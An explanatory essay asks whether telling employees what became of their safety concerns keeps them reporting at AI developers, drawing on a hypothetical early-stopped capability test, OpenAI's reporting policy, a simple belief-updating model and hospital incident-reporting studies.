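# Does telling employees what happened to their safety concerns keep them speaking up at AI developers?

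## What counts as feedback to someone who raised a safety concern?

AI developers rely partly on their staff to notice when a model, test or release decision is unsafe. An employee who reports such a problem may hear nothing back, or the company may confirm that it received the report, say what it decided, or explain why. Researchers have studied the effects of these responses mostly in hospitals and ordinary offices. The question also matters at frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because outsiders can see little of what happens there before a release.

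*Voice* means raising a concern, problem or suggestion with someone at work who could act on it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) uses a narrower idea, upward voice, which covers only what people tell someone higher in the organisation. The wider meaning suits AI developers better, because an engineer there may take a concern to a compliance team that doesn't rank above them. *Silence* means knowingly holding back a concern that one could have raised, so a person who noticed nothing wrong is not silent. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) uses a common definition from earlier work that also requires the withholding to be intentional. An *internal reporter* is someone who works for an organisation and raises a concern inside it, by name or anonymously.

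### One report from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer is about to release a model. Its safety team is running a dangerous-capability test, with ten days of trials planned to find out whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for example by planning a cyberattack. An engineer who maintains the test software sees in the logs that the trials stopped after six days. She also sees that the summary for management includes only the passing result. She writes to the compliance team, which runs the company's reporting channel, and asks that the remaining four days of trials be run before the release.

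Compliance asks two specialists to look into the engineer's report. They learn that the head of the test stopped it early because the scores had been flat since day three. Management decides to release the model without the extra trials she asked for. Because of her report, though, it also decides that a second person must approve any early stop from now on. She learns only as much of this as someone tells her.

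The next morning she might get a message that compliance has her report. This is an *acknowledgement*, and from it she learns only that the report did not get lost. A week later she might get a *status update* that two specialists are going through the logs and expect to finish by Friday. The law requires such updates in some cases. *Outcome feedback* covers what the reviewers found, what management decided and what anyone did about it. Here, she would learn that the trials did stop on day six, that the release will go ahead, and that early stops now need a second approval.

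Even this message leaves out the reasons. If the company adds that the scores had been flat for three days and that both specialists expected nothing new from four more, the engineer can check those reasons and dispute them. Because she asked for the full ten days and the company refused, the message is then also an *explained refusal*.

The company might also post a notice to all staff saying, for example, that eleven people raised concerns last quarter and that one report led to a new rule on early stops. Colleagues who would not otherwise have heard of the case then learn that a report had an effect. The engineer might not recognise her own report in the notice, and if nobody has written to her directly, she could reasonably find it a poor substitute.

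A message saying only that a review has finished is the last status update. It can be mistaken for outcome feedback, but it doesn't tell the reporter what anyone found. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises people who report misconduct an acknowledgement, an update and then follow-up about the outcome. It promises people who escalate an AI safety concern that OpenAI will follow up and "let you know when the review process has concluded". The policy also makes the compliance team responsible for communicating outcomes "to the extent appropriate", so an employee with a safety concern may well hear more than this minimum. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The group campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies and had advised OpenAI on the previous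 version.

Feedback is also separate from action. In the invented case, the rule about early stops exists whether or not anybody tells the engineer. If nobody does, she will see the release go ahead and probably conclude that her report had no effect. Hospitals have this problem too. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, lists updating the original reporter as part of the last phase in handling an incident report, and notes that some nurses call that phase a "black hole".

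### What the concern is about

What would count as a good answer depends on what the engineer thinks went wrong, and her report could be any of three things.

The employee may be reporting an incident. The trials stopped early, the summary did not mention it, and she thinks someone should know. Reviewers can establish the facts, fix any problems and tell her what they did. She has no particular stake in who turns out to be right. The national reporting system for English hospitals collects concerns of this kind, about events that harmed or could have harmed a patient.

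She may instead be alleging a breach of a rule or a company commitment, such as a published promise to complete these tests before any release. The company can then tell her whether it found a breach, but the accused colleague's privacy limits what it can say about the consequences. OpenAI, for example, promises people who report misconduct as much openness about the outcome as privacy and legal obligations allow.

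Or she may accept all the facts, agree that the rules allowed an early stop, and still think that six days of trials were too few to justify the release. She then disagrees with a judgement about risk, and reviewing the logs again will not settle that. Staff at AI developers have concerns of this kind. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that staff at both companies worry about models that have not been released. More than two dozen sources described a dangerously fast-growing gap between the power of AI and human control over it.

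When an employee escalates such a disagreement, OpenAI checks whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. Its policy rightly reminds staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The check is sensible, but if the engineer hears only that the right people had the right information, she still doesn't know why they weighed it differently from her. Those reasons are nearly all the feedback there is to give on a disagreement about risk, whereas feedback on an incident consists mostly of what was found and what was fixed.

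It can be hard to tell a safety concern from misconduct, and at OpenAI the category affects what a reporter can expect to hear. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already separated alleged misconduct, which specialised staff investigate, from concerns about business or policy decisions, including launches, which go to the teams responsible for the subject. The current version lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of an AI safety concern. It lists intentional violation of company policies on safe testing under misconduct. An engineer who sees in a log file that a test stopped early can't tell from the log whether the person who stopped it meant to break a rule, yet that intent determines which set of promises applies to her.

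The existing research covers the three kinds of concern unevenly. Studies of hospital reporting deal mainly with incidents, while studies of employee voice deal mainly with suggestions and everyday problems. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of Morrison's later review of the field, the standard questionnaires leave out reports of misconduct, harassment or fraud. So a finding that hospital staff like to hear how an incident ended is some evidence about how an engineer who reports a missing line in a summary would respond to feedback, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who thinks management has misjudged a model.

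### The causal question

A company has reviewed an employee's concern and made a decision. Compared with no answer, does a given kind of feedback change how likely the employee is to report the next problem they notice? Does it also change how likely colleagues who hear how the report went are to report problems of their own?

The comparison has to hold the company's decision fixed. Otherwise it compares people who heard that the company fixed their problem with people whose problem the company ignored, and any difference could come from the fix. In the invented case, the fair comparison is between two engineers whose reports led to the same release and the same new rule, only one of whom got a letter about it. The comparison also has to separate the kinds of feedback. If a hospital introduces thank-you messages, a newsletter and faster repairs in the same month and reports go up, nobody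 can tell which one caused the increase.

The question should include colleagues because they far outnumber the people who report concerns. They may learn about a case from a notice to all staff, or over lunch from the engineer who raised the concern. She might tell them that she wrote to compliance two months ago and has heard nothing. A private answer to her, or the lack of one, can therefore affect them too.

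Using a company's existing records to compare reporters who got an answer with those who did not would probably be misleading. Reviewers are likely to write back at more length to people who send clear and important reports, and those people might have reported again anyway. A department with an attentive manager may have both more answers and more reports, even if neither causes the other. To isolate the effect of the answer, researchers would ideally assign reporters at random to different kinds of answer, or at least find a change in practice that had nothing to do with the reporters.

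### Measuring whether people keep reporting

The easiest thing to measure is what people say they would do in a situation researchers describe. In one scenario that Lainidi and colleagues reproduce, a nurse has just seen a good friend give an antibiotic to the wrong patient, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how likely they are to ask the friend to report it. Other researchers ask how often people spoke up in the past, or how easy it is to speak up in their department. Lainidi and colleagues counted 45 different measures in 76 studies of healthcare staff. Researchers observed what people did in only seven of those studies.

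People are not very accurate about whether they raised a concern, even minutes later. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) staged a hazard in a laboratory. A research assistant announced a plan to walk across a plank resting on two chairs, although its stated maximum load was 30 kilograms. Of the 75 participants, 51 said afterwards that they had been concerned, but only 26 of those 51 had said anything at the time. When asked whether they had raised a concern, 19 per cent of participants gave an answer that did not match what the researchers had observed. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the assistant only sat on the plank, 23 per cent did so, and they tended to claim they had spoken up when they had not. The participants were mostly students, with no career at stake and no history with the assistant, so the exact rates mean little for an AI developer.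 The mismatch between what people did and what they reported is harder to dismiss, and an employee with a reputation to protect may have more reason to misremember.

The experiment also shows why it is hard to count people who withhold concerns. Of the 24 participants who were not concerned, 17 said nothing, and an observer could not have distinguished them from the 25 who were worried and kept quiet. The other seven spoke up anyway, perhaps out of caution. Noort and colleagues therefore treat having a concern and voicing it as separate dimensions. A company that sees only the reports it receives cannot tell which employees are concerned.

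Most organisations count reports, since they have the numbers already. What the count reflects can be written out:

reports = problems × share that someone notices and worries about × share of those worries that someone raises + reports with no real worry behind them

A change in the number of reports doesn't show by itself whether staff have become more willing to speak up. Suppose a developer had 100 safety problems last year, and staff worried about 40 of them and reported 20. This year the company begins telling staff what happened to their reports, and it receives 30. Staff may have reported three quarters of their 40 worries instead of half. Or they may be exactly as open as before, while the number of problems grew to 150. Or they may have sent the same 20 serious reports plus ten trivial ones, because some people had learned that they would get a nice reply. The count can also fall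 when things improve. If repairs bring the problems down to 60, and staff worry about 24 of them and report three quarters of those, the company gets 18 reports, fewer than last year.

The number of incident reports can be a poor guide to safety, even in the largest collection of reports there is. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed almost 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals. The hospitals sent in 66,931 between 2003 and 2005, while the national reporting system was spreading, and more than a million in 2013 alone. They are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous. Across hospitals, reporting rates had no significant association with mortality or patients' satisfaction, and Howell and colleagues advise against using the rates to judge how safe a hospital is. Pharmacies reported many near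 misses, which could mean either that pharmacists check prescriptions unusually closely or that more near misses happen there. *Getting the whole story*, a paper on combining staff reports with patients' complaints, likewise treats reported incidents as often reflecting reporting culture more than actual patterns of unsafe care.

Studying a single workplace over time does not remove the problem. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department where reports rose after doctors got a better tool for filing them. According to its limitations section, it is difficult to tell whether a safer culture or an easier form caused the increase, and there was no count of the errors that doctors could have reported. An AI developer that launched a new reporting line and a new feedback policy together would have the same difficulty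 separating their effects.

The quality of reports helps with one of these ambiguities. If the extra reports are trivial, a reviewer who doesn't know which writers got feedback should notice. The reviewer could check whether each report contains enough for someone to act on: what happened, when, and what may have contributed. According to AHRQ, hospital reports that describe an error contain such details much more often than reports that describe only the harm to a patient. Feedback might improve reports even if their number stays the same, because reporters who learn what reviewers could and could not use know what to write next time.

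The measure closest to the causal question is whether someone who has reported once reports again when there is reason to. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, distinguishes the barriers to speaking up once from what influences the decision to do it again, and describes research on the repeated decision as fairly new. Repeat reporting is hard to measure. Most people at an AI developer will seldom have a serious concern, let alone two during a study. Anyone who gives up on the company and resigns drops out of the figures. If the channel is anonymous, an engineer's second report can't be linked to her first unless the system lets her keep the same pseudonym. The hardest part is knowing whether there was reason to report again, because an engineer who files nothing for a year may have lost faith in the channel or may have seen nothing wrong. To find out which, the company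 has to ask her whether she noticed anything she decided not to report, and then it is relying on self-reports again.

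## Why would an answer change whether people speak up again?

Researchers mostly explain why employees keep concerns to themselves by fear or futility. *Futility* is the belief that speaking up will change nothing. Fear here is the worry that speaking up will hurt them, and its opposite is *psychological safety*, the belief that nobody will punish people for speaking up or hold it against them. If the engineer learns that her report led to a new rule on early stops, she has evidence that reporting works, but she still doesn't know whether the head of the test resents her for it. How much feedback can help therefore depends partly on whether fear or futility is keeping people quiet.

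### How common each reason is

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss. Twelve people feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 11 feared damaging a relationship they depended on, 10 thought speaking up would make no difference, 9 feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion, and 8 did not want to embarrass or harm somebody else. Most gave more than one reason, so the numbers overlap, and with so few people the order could easily have come out differently. The wording of the questions may also have led more people to mention fear, because the interviewers asked about times when people felt they could not speak openly. Someone who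 kept quiet because speaking up did not seem worth the trouble might not have recognised that description.

In two surveys, futility was a more common reason than fear for not speaking up. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 per cent of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because raising them seemed futile, and 20 per cent because they feared personal consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from an article co-written by Ethan Burris, who studies employee voice. The same article describes a large multinational where futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. But that comparison is about ideas, and people probably have less to fear from making a suggestion than from reporting that a colleague cut a safety test short.

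These results conflict less than they seem to. "Personal consequences" sounds close to what Milliken and colleagues called retaliation, and in their interviews, too, futility was slightly more common than retaliation. Fear was more common than futility only when it included worries about reputation and working relationships. Those worries seem relevant to an AI developer, where an engineer may be sure she won't be fired but still not want the release team to see her as the person who holds things up.

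The same event can also make an employee both afraid to speak up and convinced that it is futile. One woman in a financial firm told Milliken and colleagues that someone else had taken an issue to the boss and got a harsh reply. She concluded that she would get nowhere and would only look bad. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which a sense of powerlessness played a key part in silence. A person without power has reason to believe both that speaking up is risky and that it won't change anything.

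Employees seem to distinguish fear from resignation when researchers ask about them separately. In *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021) asked 8,222 employees in 33 countries how often they had kept quiet out of fear, out of resignation, to protect others or for selfish reasons. The answers fitted four distinct but correlated motives better than one general tendency to keep quiet. Silence out of resignation was more common in countries where people accept large differences in power, but silence out of fear was not. Knoll and colleagues suggest that fear may depend more on things close to the employee, such as leadership and the mood of the team. Their samples did not represent whole countries, so this is weak evidence at best. If they are right, a central compliance team may have trouble reducing fear at all, even if it writes good letters.

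There is less evidence on why people at technology companies do or don't speak up. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win* describes a survey of 6,000 employees in one Microsoft business unit. Of these, 17.5 per cent said they did not speak up to their managers at all, and another 47.1 per cent said they spoke up on five or fewer of 15 topics. The figures don't separate people who were holding something back from people who had nothing to raise.

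### Perceived impact and psychological safety

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) is the main challenge to researchers' long-held assumption that silence is simply the absence of voice, so that whatever increases one reduces the other. In her later review of 158 papers, Morrison treats it as a finding the field has to absorb. Sherf and his colleagues start from the idea that people have one psychological system for pursuing what they want and another for avoiding threats. They class speaking up as pursuit, since the speaker is trying to bring about a change, and silence as avoidance. Voice should then depend mostly on *perceived impact*, the belief that speaking up will make a difference, and silence mostly on psychological safety.

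According to Psych Safety's summary of their paper, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf and colleagues argue that reporting a danger counts as pursuit, even though its purpose is to avoid harm, because the reporter takes on a personal risk to protect the group. Their data supported this.

A meta-analysis pooled results from 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents for voice (speaking up) and about 12,500 for silence (holding back). The correlation between the two was only −0.15, so they share about 2 per cent of their variation. People who speak up more than others hold back only very slightly less. A person either raises a particular concern or doesn't, but over half a year an engineer may raise nine concerns and keep quiet about the two that involve her own boss. People who notice more problems also have more concerns to raise or withhold.

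Sherf and colleagues then calculated each predictor's share of the variation that the predictors explained together. Perceived impact accounted for 67 per cent of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28 per cent. For silence, safety accounted for 85 per cent and impact for 11. These shares don't measure how much of people's behaviour has other causes.

A second study followed employees for six months and showed the same pattern, both between people and from month to month. Whether people spoke up or kept silent in one month did not predict their later beliefs about impact or safety, which counts against the idea that the beliefs are only a consequence of the behaviour. The pattern also held in a further replication that controlled for how reward-seeking or threat-avoiding each person was by temperament. This is good evidence for a link between perceived impact and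 speaking up, but it is observational, so an attentive manager could be the cause of both. Sherf and colleagues also measured beliefs, whereas a company can only send messages that may change them.

The reasons people give for staying silent only partly match these results. A quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave futility as a reason, but beliefs about impact accounted for little of the variation in silence in the meta-analysis. People may find it easier to tell a researcher that speaking up was pointless than that they were afraid. Or those who have given up on a subject may no longer think of themselves as withholding anything.

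If Sherf and colleagues are right, telling people what happened to their reports should mainly increase voice, because it makes speaking up seem less futile. It may not reduce fear, since a letter about the new approval rule contains nothing about how the company treats people who complain. A developer that began sending such letters might therefore receive more of the kinds of reports staff already felt able to make, without hearing the concerns they were afraid to raise. Morrison describes a similar pattern with formal channels such as suggestion boxes. Employees with more access to these channels used them for helpful ideas but were still selective about raising anything that might disturb group harmony.

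UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, an article for managers, recommends encouraging voice by explaining what was done with people's ideas and, if any were dropped, why. To reduce silence, it recommends protecting people who raise sensitive subjects from backlash. The advice to explain is sensible, but Sherf and colleagues, whose research it draws on, did not test whether explanations raise perceived impact.

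### A simple model of the decision

Burris and his fellow researcher Jim Detert call the decision to speak up a "voice calculus", in which people, as Greater Good Magazine's *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work* (2023) quotes them, "weigh the expected success and benefits of speaking up against the risks". A simple version is that a person reports a concern if

p × V > c

where p is the chance, as she sees it, that the report will have an effect, V is what that effect is worth to her, and c is what reporting costs her personally. Futility is a low p, and fear is a high c. Suppose the engineer puts V at 100 and c at 40. She then speaks only if p is above 0.40.

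She can't know p, so she has to estimate it from experience. We can write her estimate as a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) describes someone who judges as if she had seen *a* successes and *b* failures, and her best guess is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A new employee with an open mind might start at Beta(2, 2), which gives 0.50. Each report that she thinks had an effect adds one to *a*, and each failure adds one to *b*.

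Now suppose she raises two separate concerns in the same week. Three months later, one of the following is true.

| What she hears about the two reports | Her belief | p | p × V | Does she report the next concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and she counts both as failures | Beta(2, 4) | 0.33 | 33 | No |
| The company acted on one of them | Beta(3, 3) | 0.50 | 50 | Yes |
| The company acted on neither | Beta(2, 4) | 0.33 | 33 | No |

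If the company acted on one of her reports, it lost her next report by not telling her. If it acted on neither, an honest letter would leave her estimate exactly where silence left it. In this model, then, information alone helps only where the company is already acting on reports and staff can't see it. Even if she had sent just one report and heard nothing, her estimate would have been exactly 0.40, already too low for her to report again.

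The same holds over a longer run. Suppose an engineer has sent ten reports. If she hears nothing and counts them all as failures, p is 2/14, or 0.14. If she learns that the company acted on two, p rises to 0.29, which is still too low for her to keep reporting. If it acted on six, p is 0.57 and she keeps reporting. Full information moves her estimate towards the company's real record, and a poor record will eventually discourage her from reporting.

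Honest feedback can even reduce reporting. The engineer might not take silence to mean that her concerns were refused, perhaps because colleagues have told her that the company never replies to anyone. Her estimate would then stay at 0.50, while a truthful letter about two refusals would lower it to 0.33. A company that doesn't act on concerns can therefore keep staff reporting for a while by not telling them the outcomes.

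A refusal may discourage her less if the company explains it. If the company says it refused the extra trials because the scores had been flat, she may decide that the refusal depended on the details of that case and doesn't tell her much about next time. If she counted each of two such refusals as a quarter of a failure, her estimate would be 0.44, and she would still report. Experiments would be needed to show whether explained refusals affect real employees this way.

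Once the engineer stops reporting, she can no longer learn from her own reports whether the company acts on them. The company might get a new head of compliance and start acting on most reports, but she would have no successes of her own to count. Milliken and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a sense of futility can turn into learned helplessness, where people stop trying because they no longer expect their actions to matter. News about other people's reports can change her estimate. If it is 0.33 and she reads that a colleague's report led to a change, and gives that report the same weight as one of her own, she moves to Beta(3, 4), or 0.43, and speaks up again. Bad news about colleagues can also affect whether people speak up. In the interviews, some employees had learned to keep quiet from what happened to their colleagues, without having tried speaking up themselves.

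A larger V makes the engineer harder to discourage. If she thought a release could do enormous harm and put V at 1,000, she would speak at any p above 0.04, and two disappointments would leave p well above that. So people who come to see speaking up as futile should stop raising middling problems before grave ones. But they may give up on the gravest concerns sooner than this suggests, because a request to delay a release is much harder to grant than a request to correct a summary. For those concerns, p may start far lower, and c is probably higher too.

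Raising c shows how fear can cancel the benefit of feedback. If c is 60 instead of 40, because her manager plays golf with the head of the test, she needs p above 0.60 to speak up. Good news about one of two reports leaves p at 0.50, so she stays silent, though good news about both would raise it to 0.67 and she would speak. Enough impact can always outweigh fear in this formula, but the finding that perceived impact has little to do with silence gives reason to doubt that people weigh one against the other so smoothly.

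Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to speak up to this sort of calculation, but object that the calculation leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember things that fit their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. Raising a problem can also be stressful even when nobody retaliates. According to Morrison, it tends to make people more anxious, while making a suggestion tends to make them proud.

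### Being heard without influence

In this model, an answer matters only because it helps people judge their chance of changing something. A rival account is that people also value being heard for its own sake. The engineer may want someone competent to have understood her worry about the missing four days. She may also take a careful reply as a sign that the company respects her judgement, even though the release goes ahead.

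This adds a term to the formula, so that she reports if p × V + h > c, where h is what being heard is worth to her. Suppose h is 15. After two refusals p × V is 33 and the total is 48, so she keeps reporting, whereas in the simpler model she stopped. A third refusal brings the total to about 44, and a fourth to exactly 40, which is no longer more than c, so she stops. Good listening would keep her reporting indefinitely only if h were larger than c on its own. h could also be negative if people who get a say without influence feel worse treated than people who get no say, a pattern researchers call the frustration effect.

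If only p matters, a developer that acts on very few concerns has little to gain from answering them well, and should instead change how it makes decisions. If h matters too, a thoughtful reply is worth sending even when the developer decides not to act on the concern.

The studies of fear and futility can't show whether employees stay silent because they expect no change or because they expect no one to listen, since their measures combine the two. Milliken and colleagues counted both "speaking up will not make a difference" and "recipient will not be responsive" as futility. One man in the entertainment industry told them that his trouble was less in communicating than in his superiors' inability to hear him, which could mean that they didn't pay attention or that they didn't act on what he said. Knoll and colleagues likewise define resigned silence by the belief that speaking up changes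 nothing and that the people who would hear it are not interested. UNC Executive Development also combines the two under "perceived impact", advising managers to make employees believe that their ideas will be heard and considered and may affect decisions.

An experiment could help distinguish the value of being heard from the belief that reporting leads to change. Researchers could take employees whose requests management has already refused and randomly send half of them a bare refusal. The other half would get a refusal from someone who accurately restates the concern and answers the argument, but reports no action and promises none. If more people in the second group reported their next concern, being heard might be the cause. But they might also have concluded that a company that reads concerns so carefully is more likely to act next time, which would fit the belief model. So the researchers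 would need to ask everyone how likely they think their next report is to change anything. If the second group reported more but did not give higher estimates, that would favour the value of being heard.

They could also remove influence altogether by inviting comments on a decision that is final and won't lead to later ones, and telling everyone so. An employee who cares only about influence would have no reason to write. If people write anyway, and those who get an attentive reply are more likely to write the next time the company invites such comments, the belief model is incomplete. Higher ratings of the process's fairness would not be enough to show this, since an engineer can feel fairly treated and still decide that her next report isn't worth the trouble.

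## Do hospital staff report more when they are told what happened?

In US hospitals, staff who say they hear more about errors also tend to say that more errors get reported. In St. Jude's *Patient safety benefits when hospitals provide feedback to staff who report errors* (2016), Jonathan Burlison, James Hoffman and colleagues analysed answers to a standard questionnaire from 223,412 people in 967 hospitals between 2008 and 2011. They looked at ten aspects of safety culture, including support from management and whether staff feel that their mistakes count against them. Feedback about errors had the strongest link with reporting. This was true for mistakes caught before they reached the patient, mistakes that could not have hurt anyone, and mistakes that could have.

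Based on this result, Hoffman suggested that getting more reports "may be as simple as" giving better feedback, for instance by thanking people and telling them what the hospital is doing about the problem. Hospitals probably lose little by following this advice, but the study can't show that it works, because the same people rated both the feedback and the reporting on the same form.

### Two scores from one questionnaire

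*Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture* describes a questionnaire whose reporting score combines three questions about whether different kinds of mistakes get reported. None asks how many reports the respondent has written. The feedback score combines three more: whether staff hear about errors that happen, whether they get feedback about changes that followed from reports, and whether they discuss how to prevent errors. Only the second is about outcome feedback, and a ward newsletter would count as much as a personal letter. That question also assumes that somebody filed reports and that changes followed, so a ward that reports nothing will almost automatically score badly on it.

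When the same staff rate both feedback and reporting, their general mood can make the two look linked, a problem researchers call common method variance. Suppose two wards each report half of their mistakes and get the same monthly bulletin about them. Staff on one ward like their manager and give the ward four out of five for nearly everything, including feedback and reporting. Staff on the other are fed up and give it three. Across many such pairs of wards, ratings of feedback would perfectly predict ratings of reporting, although the wards don't differ in either. A sample of 223,412 people doesn't reduce this problem, because a large sample reduces only chance errors.

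Reporting may also produce feedback, because a manager whose ward files ten reports a month has more to discuss at the morning meeting than one whose ward files one a year. Or a conscientious head nurse may both tell staff about errors and keep reminding them to report.

The questionnaire also asks how many reports the respondent has personally filed in the past twelve months. The link between feedback and this number seems much weaker. El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues (2011), in *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, analysed both measures for 6,807 staff of 68 Lebanese hospitals. Feedback was again the strongest of the ten predictors of staff's general impression of how often mistakes get reported. Among people who gave the same answers on the other nine aspects and had similar jobs and hospitals, each extra point on the five-point feedback scale went with 0.366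 of a point more on the five-point reporting scale. The equivalent figure for the next strongest predictor, a sense that the hospital learns and improves, was 0.159.

The reports that people had filed themselves were counted in three categories: none, one to five, and more than five. Each extra point of feedback multiplied the odds of being in a higher category by 1.17 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.32), which can't be compared directly with the 0.366 because the two are on different scales. About 60 per cent of the Lebanese staff had filed no report in the past year. If 40 per cent of people at one level of feedback had filed at least one report, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 44 per cent of people one point higher would have.

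A one-point difference in feedback is also large, more than the standard deviation of the scores. People who had filed more than five reports described almost the same amount of feedback as people who had filed none, with average scores of 4.08 and 3.90.

Some of the gap between the two results may exist because the second measure is crude. Its three categories lose a lot of information, people forget what they filed, and a pharmacist comes across more errors in a year than a clerk. But the quality and safety staff's answers are a reason to distrust the general impression more than the count of reports. Thirty per cent of them had filed more than five reports, the highest share of any group, yet as a group they gave the lowest rating to how often mistakes get reported, presumably because they know how much goes unreported.

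El-Jardali and colleagues took precautions against common method variance, such as keeping answers anonymous and varying the order of the questions. These steps may make people more candid, but a nurse's frustration can still make all her answers more negative.

Even so, feedback was the only one of the ten aspects with a clearly positive link to the number of reports people had filed. The link with freedom from blame was weaker and could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.10, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.22). This roughly fits Sherf and colleagues' data, in which speaking up depended more on perceived impact than on psychological safety. But the Lebanese hospitals may not be a fair test of safety, because their staff rated them only about 2.6 out of five for not punishing errors, so the study included few people who felt really safe.

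### Hearing nothing

Most people who report an incident in English hospitals may never get feedback. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 studies of how the English health service dealt with incidents before it adopted a new framework in 2022. One of the studies, a 2018 questionnaire by Bovis and colleagues, covered 267 doctors, nurses and other staff in five hospitals. Two thirds of them had reported an incident. Of those, 28 per cent said they had received feedback, 33 per cent felt that the hospital had resolved the main problem, and 60 per cent had noticed similar incidents happening again.

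More people thought the hospital had solved their problem than had heard from the hospital, so at least a few must have inferred this from what they saw at work. Others may have had their problem solved without finding out. Just telling these people should help them, but Bovis and colleagues' figures can't show how many there are.

Louch and colleagues also review a questionnaire of 581 clinicians at 11 English hospital organisations. Those who didn't report gave lack of feedback as one reason, along with lack of time and the feeling that nobody would act. Some felt that staff filled in reports to meet targets, not to improve care. In focus groups with 52 staff of a mental health provider, time was the biggest barrier, and most participants thought the forms had to be filled in immediately. Feedback can't do much about lack of time, so a nurse with eight patients and a long form may skip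 the report even if she is sure that someone will read it and reply.

Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues held 23 focus groups with 123 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, therapists and managers in three South African public hospitals for *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (2026). Participants said they rarely heard what happened to the incident forms they sent in. One doctor said that some cases go to a patient safety group, but mostly senior doctors attend it, so juniors just fill in the form and "don't even know what happens". A nurse saw no point in reporting to people who demand reports and never come back with an answer.

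Some doctors in the same focus groups had complaints that a reply would not have fixed. "I filled in hundreds of PSIs, but nothing has happened," one said, using the local name for the forms. The incidents from three years earlier were still occurring. Another doctor described patients falling from broken beds that the hospital had no budget to replace, and said problems like this make people not bother to report. These doctors already had a fair idea of the outcome, so a truthful reply would probably not have changed their minds.

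Other participants were afraid. One nurse expected to face a disciplinary hearing and lose her job if she reported. Another said that she and a colleague had already received warnings because patients on their wards had developed pressure ulcers. Both nurses stayed silent because of how the hospital responded or how they expected it to respond. Managers told Dlaba and colleagues that they had no training in responding to errors and no agreed way to do it, which may explain why a few other participants had such different experiences. One doctor, for example, felt comfortable reporting because a senior colleague always turned the error into a lesson.

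The pharmacists recorded minor prescription errors in their own file, which stayed in the pharmacy, compiled the cases every month and discussed them at a quarterly committee. They were reporting regularly and learning what came of their reports, but none of these reports appeared in the national system.

Interviews are good for finding out what staff resent, but less useful for predicting what they would do if the hospital changed. Someone who says "I stopped because nobody answered" may have had several reasons and picked the one that is easiest to say in front of colleagues. To learn more, a hospital has to start answering reports and see whether reporting changes.

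### Three programmes for resident doctors

Several US teaching hospitals have tried to get more reports from residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Residents see much of what goes wrong but report little of it. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, they accounted for less than 1 per cent of reports. That hospital and two others published their results, but none had a control group, so they can only compare residents' reporting before and after the change.

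The programme at a 650-bed hospital in Des Moines, Iowa, gave feedback the largest role. A survey in *Improving Resident Physician Participation in Reporting Patient Safety and Quality Concerns* (Craig, Smith and Shaeffer, 2024) had found that only about a fifth of residents used the reporting system. The two main reasons were that residents didn't know how to use it and never heard how the hospital was dealing with their concerns. In the 2021–2022 academic year, the hospital introduced a two-minute video and a one-page handout on how to report. A council of residents and hospital leaders also began to review every report from a resident at a monthly meeting, after which the resident got an email about what the hospital had done or would do. The following year, the hospital also required every first-year resident to file at least one report.

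Before the programme, 24 of the 122 residents filed 29 reports in a year. In the programme's second year, 75 residents filed 136. The new rule accounts for much of this increase. Of the 51 additional reporters, 28 were first-years, who were required to report. The other 23 were more senior residents. The rule didn't apply to them, yet the number who reported rose from 14 to 37. That is a large improvement, but they had also seen the video and may have picked up the habit from the first-years. The programme's first year would have been the most informative, because residents already got the emails and nobody had to report, but Craig and colleagues compare only the year before the programme with its second year.

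Their totals give a hint that repeat reporting increased. Before, 24 residents filed 29 reports, so only five were repeat reports, compared with 61 when 75 residents filed 136. Many residents therefore reported again in the same year, which had been rare, and the rule can't explain this because it asked for only one report. But Craig and colleagues don't give the order of events, so some residents may have sent their second report before they got an answer to the first.

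The hospital also surveyed residents through a link in each feedback email, and 57 of the 75 reporters answered. Forty-six were satisfied with the information they had received about their concern. Thirty-nine said their experience made them more likely to report again, 16 said it made no difference and two said they were less likely to. This is encouraging, but the question covered the whole experience of using the system, so a resident might have answered "more likely" because the form was easy to fill in, not because of the email. Every respondent had received feedback, so there is no comparison group. Residents were also predicting their own behaviour, and they gave their answers to the people who ran the programme.

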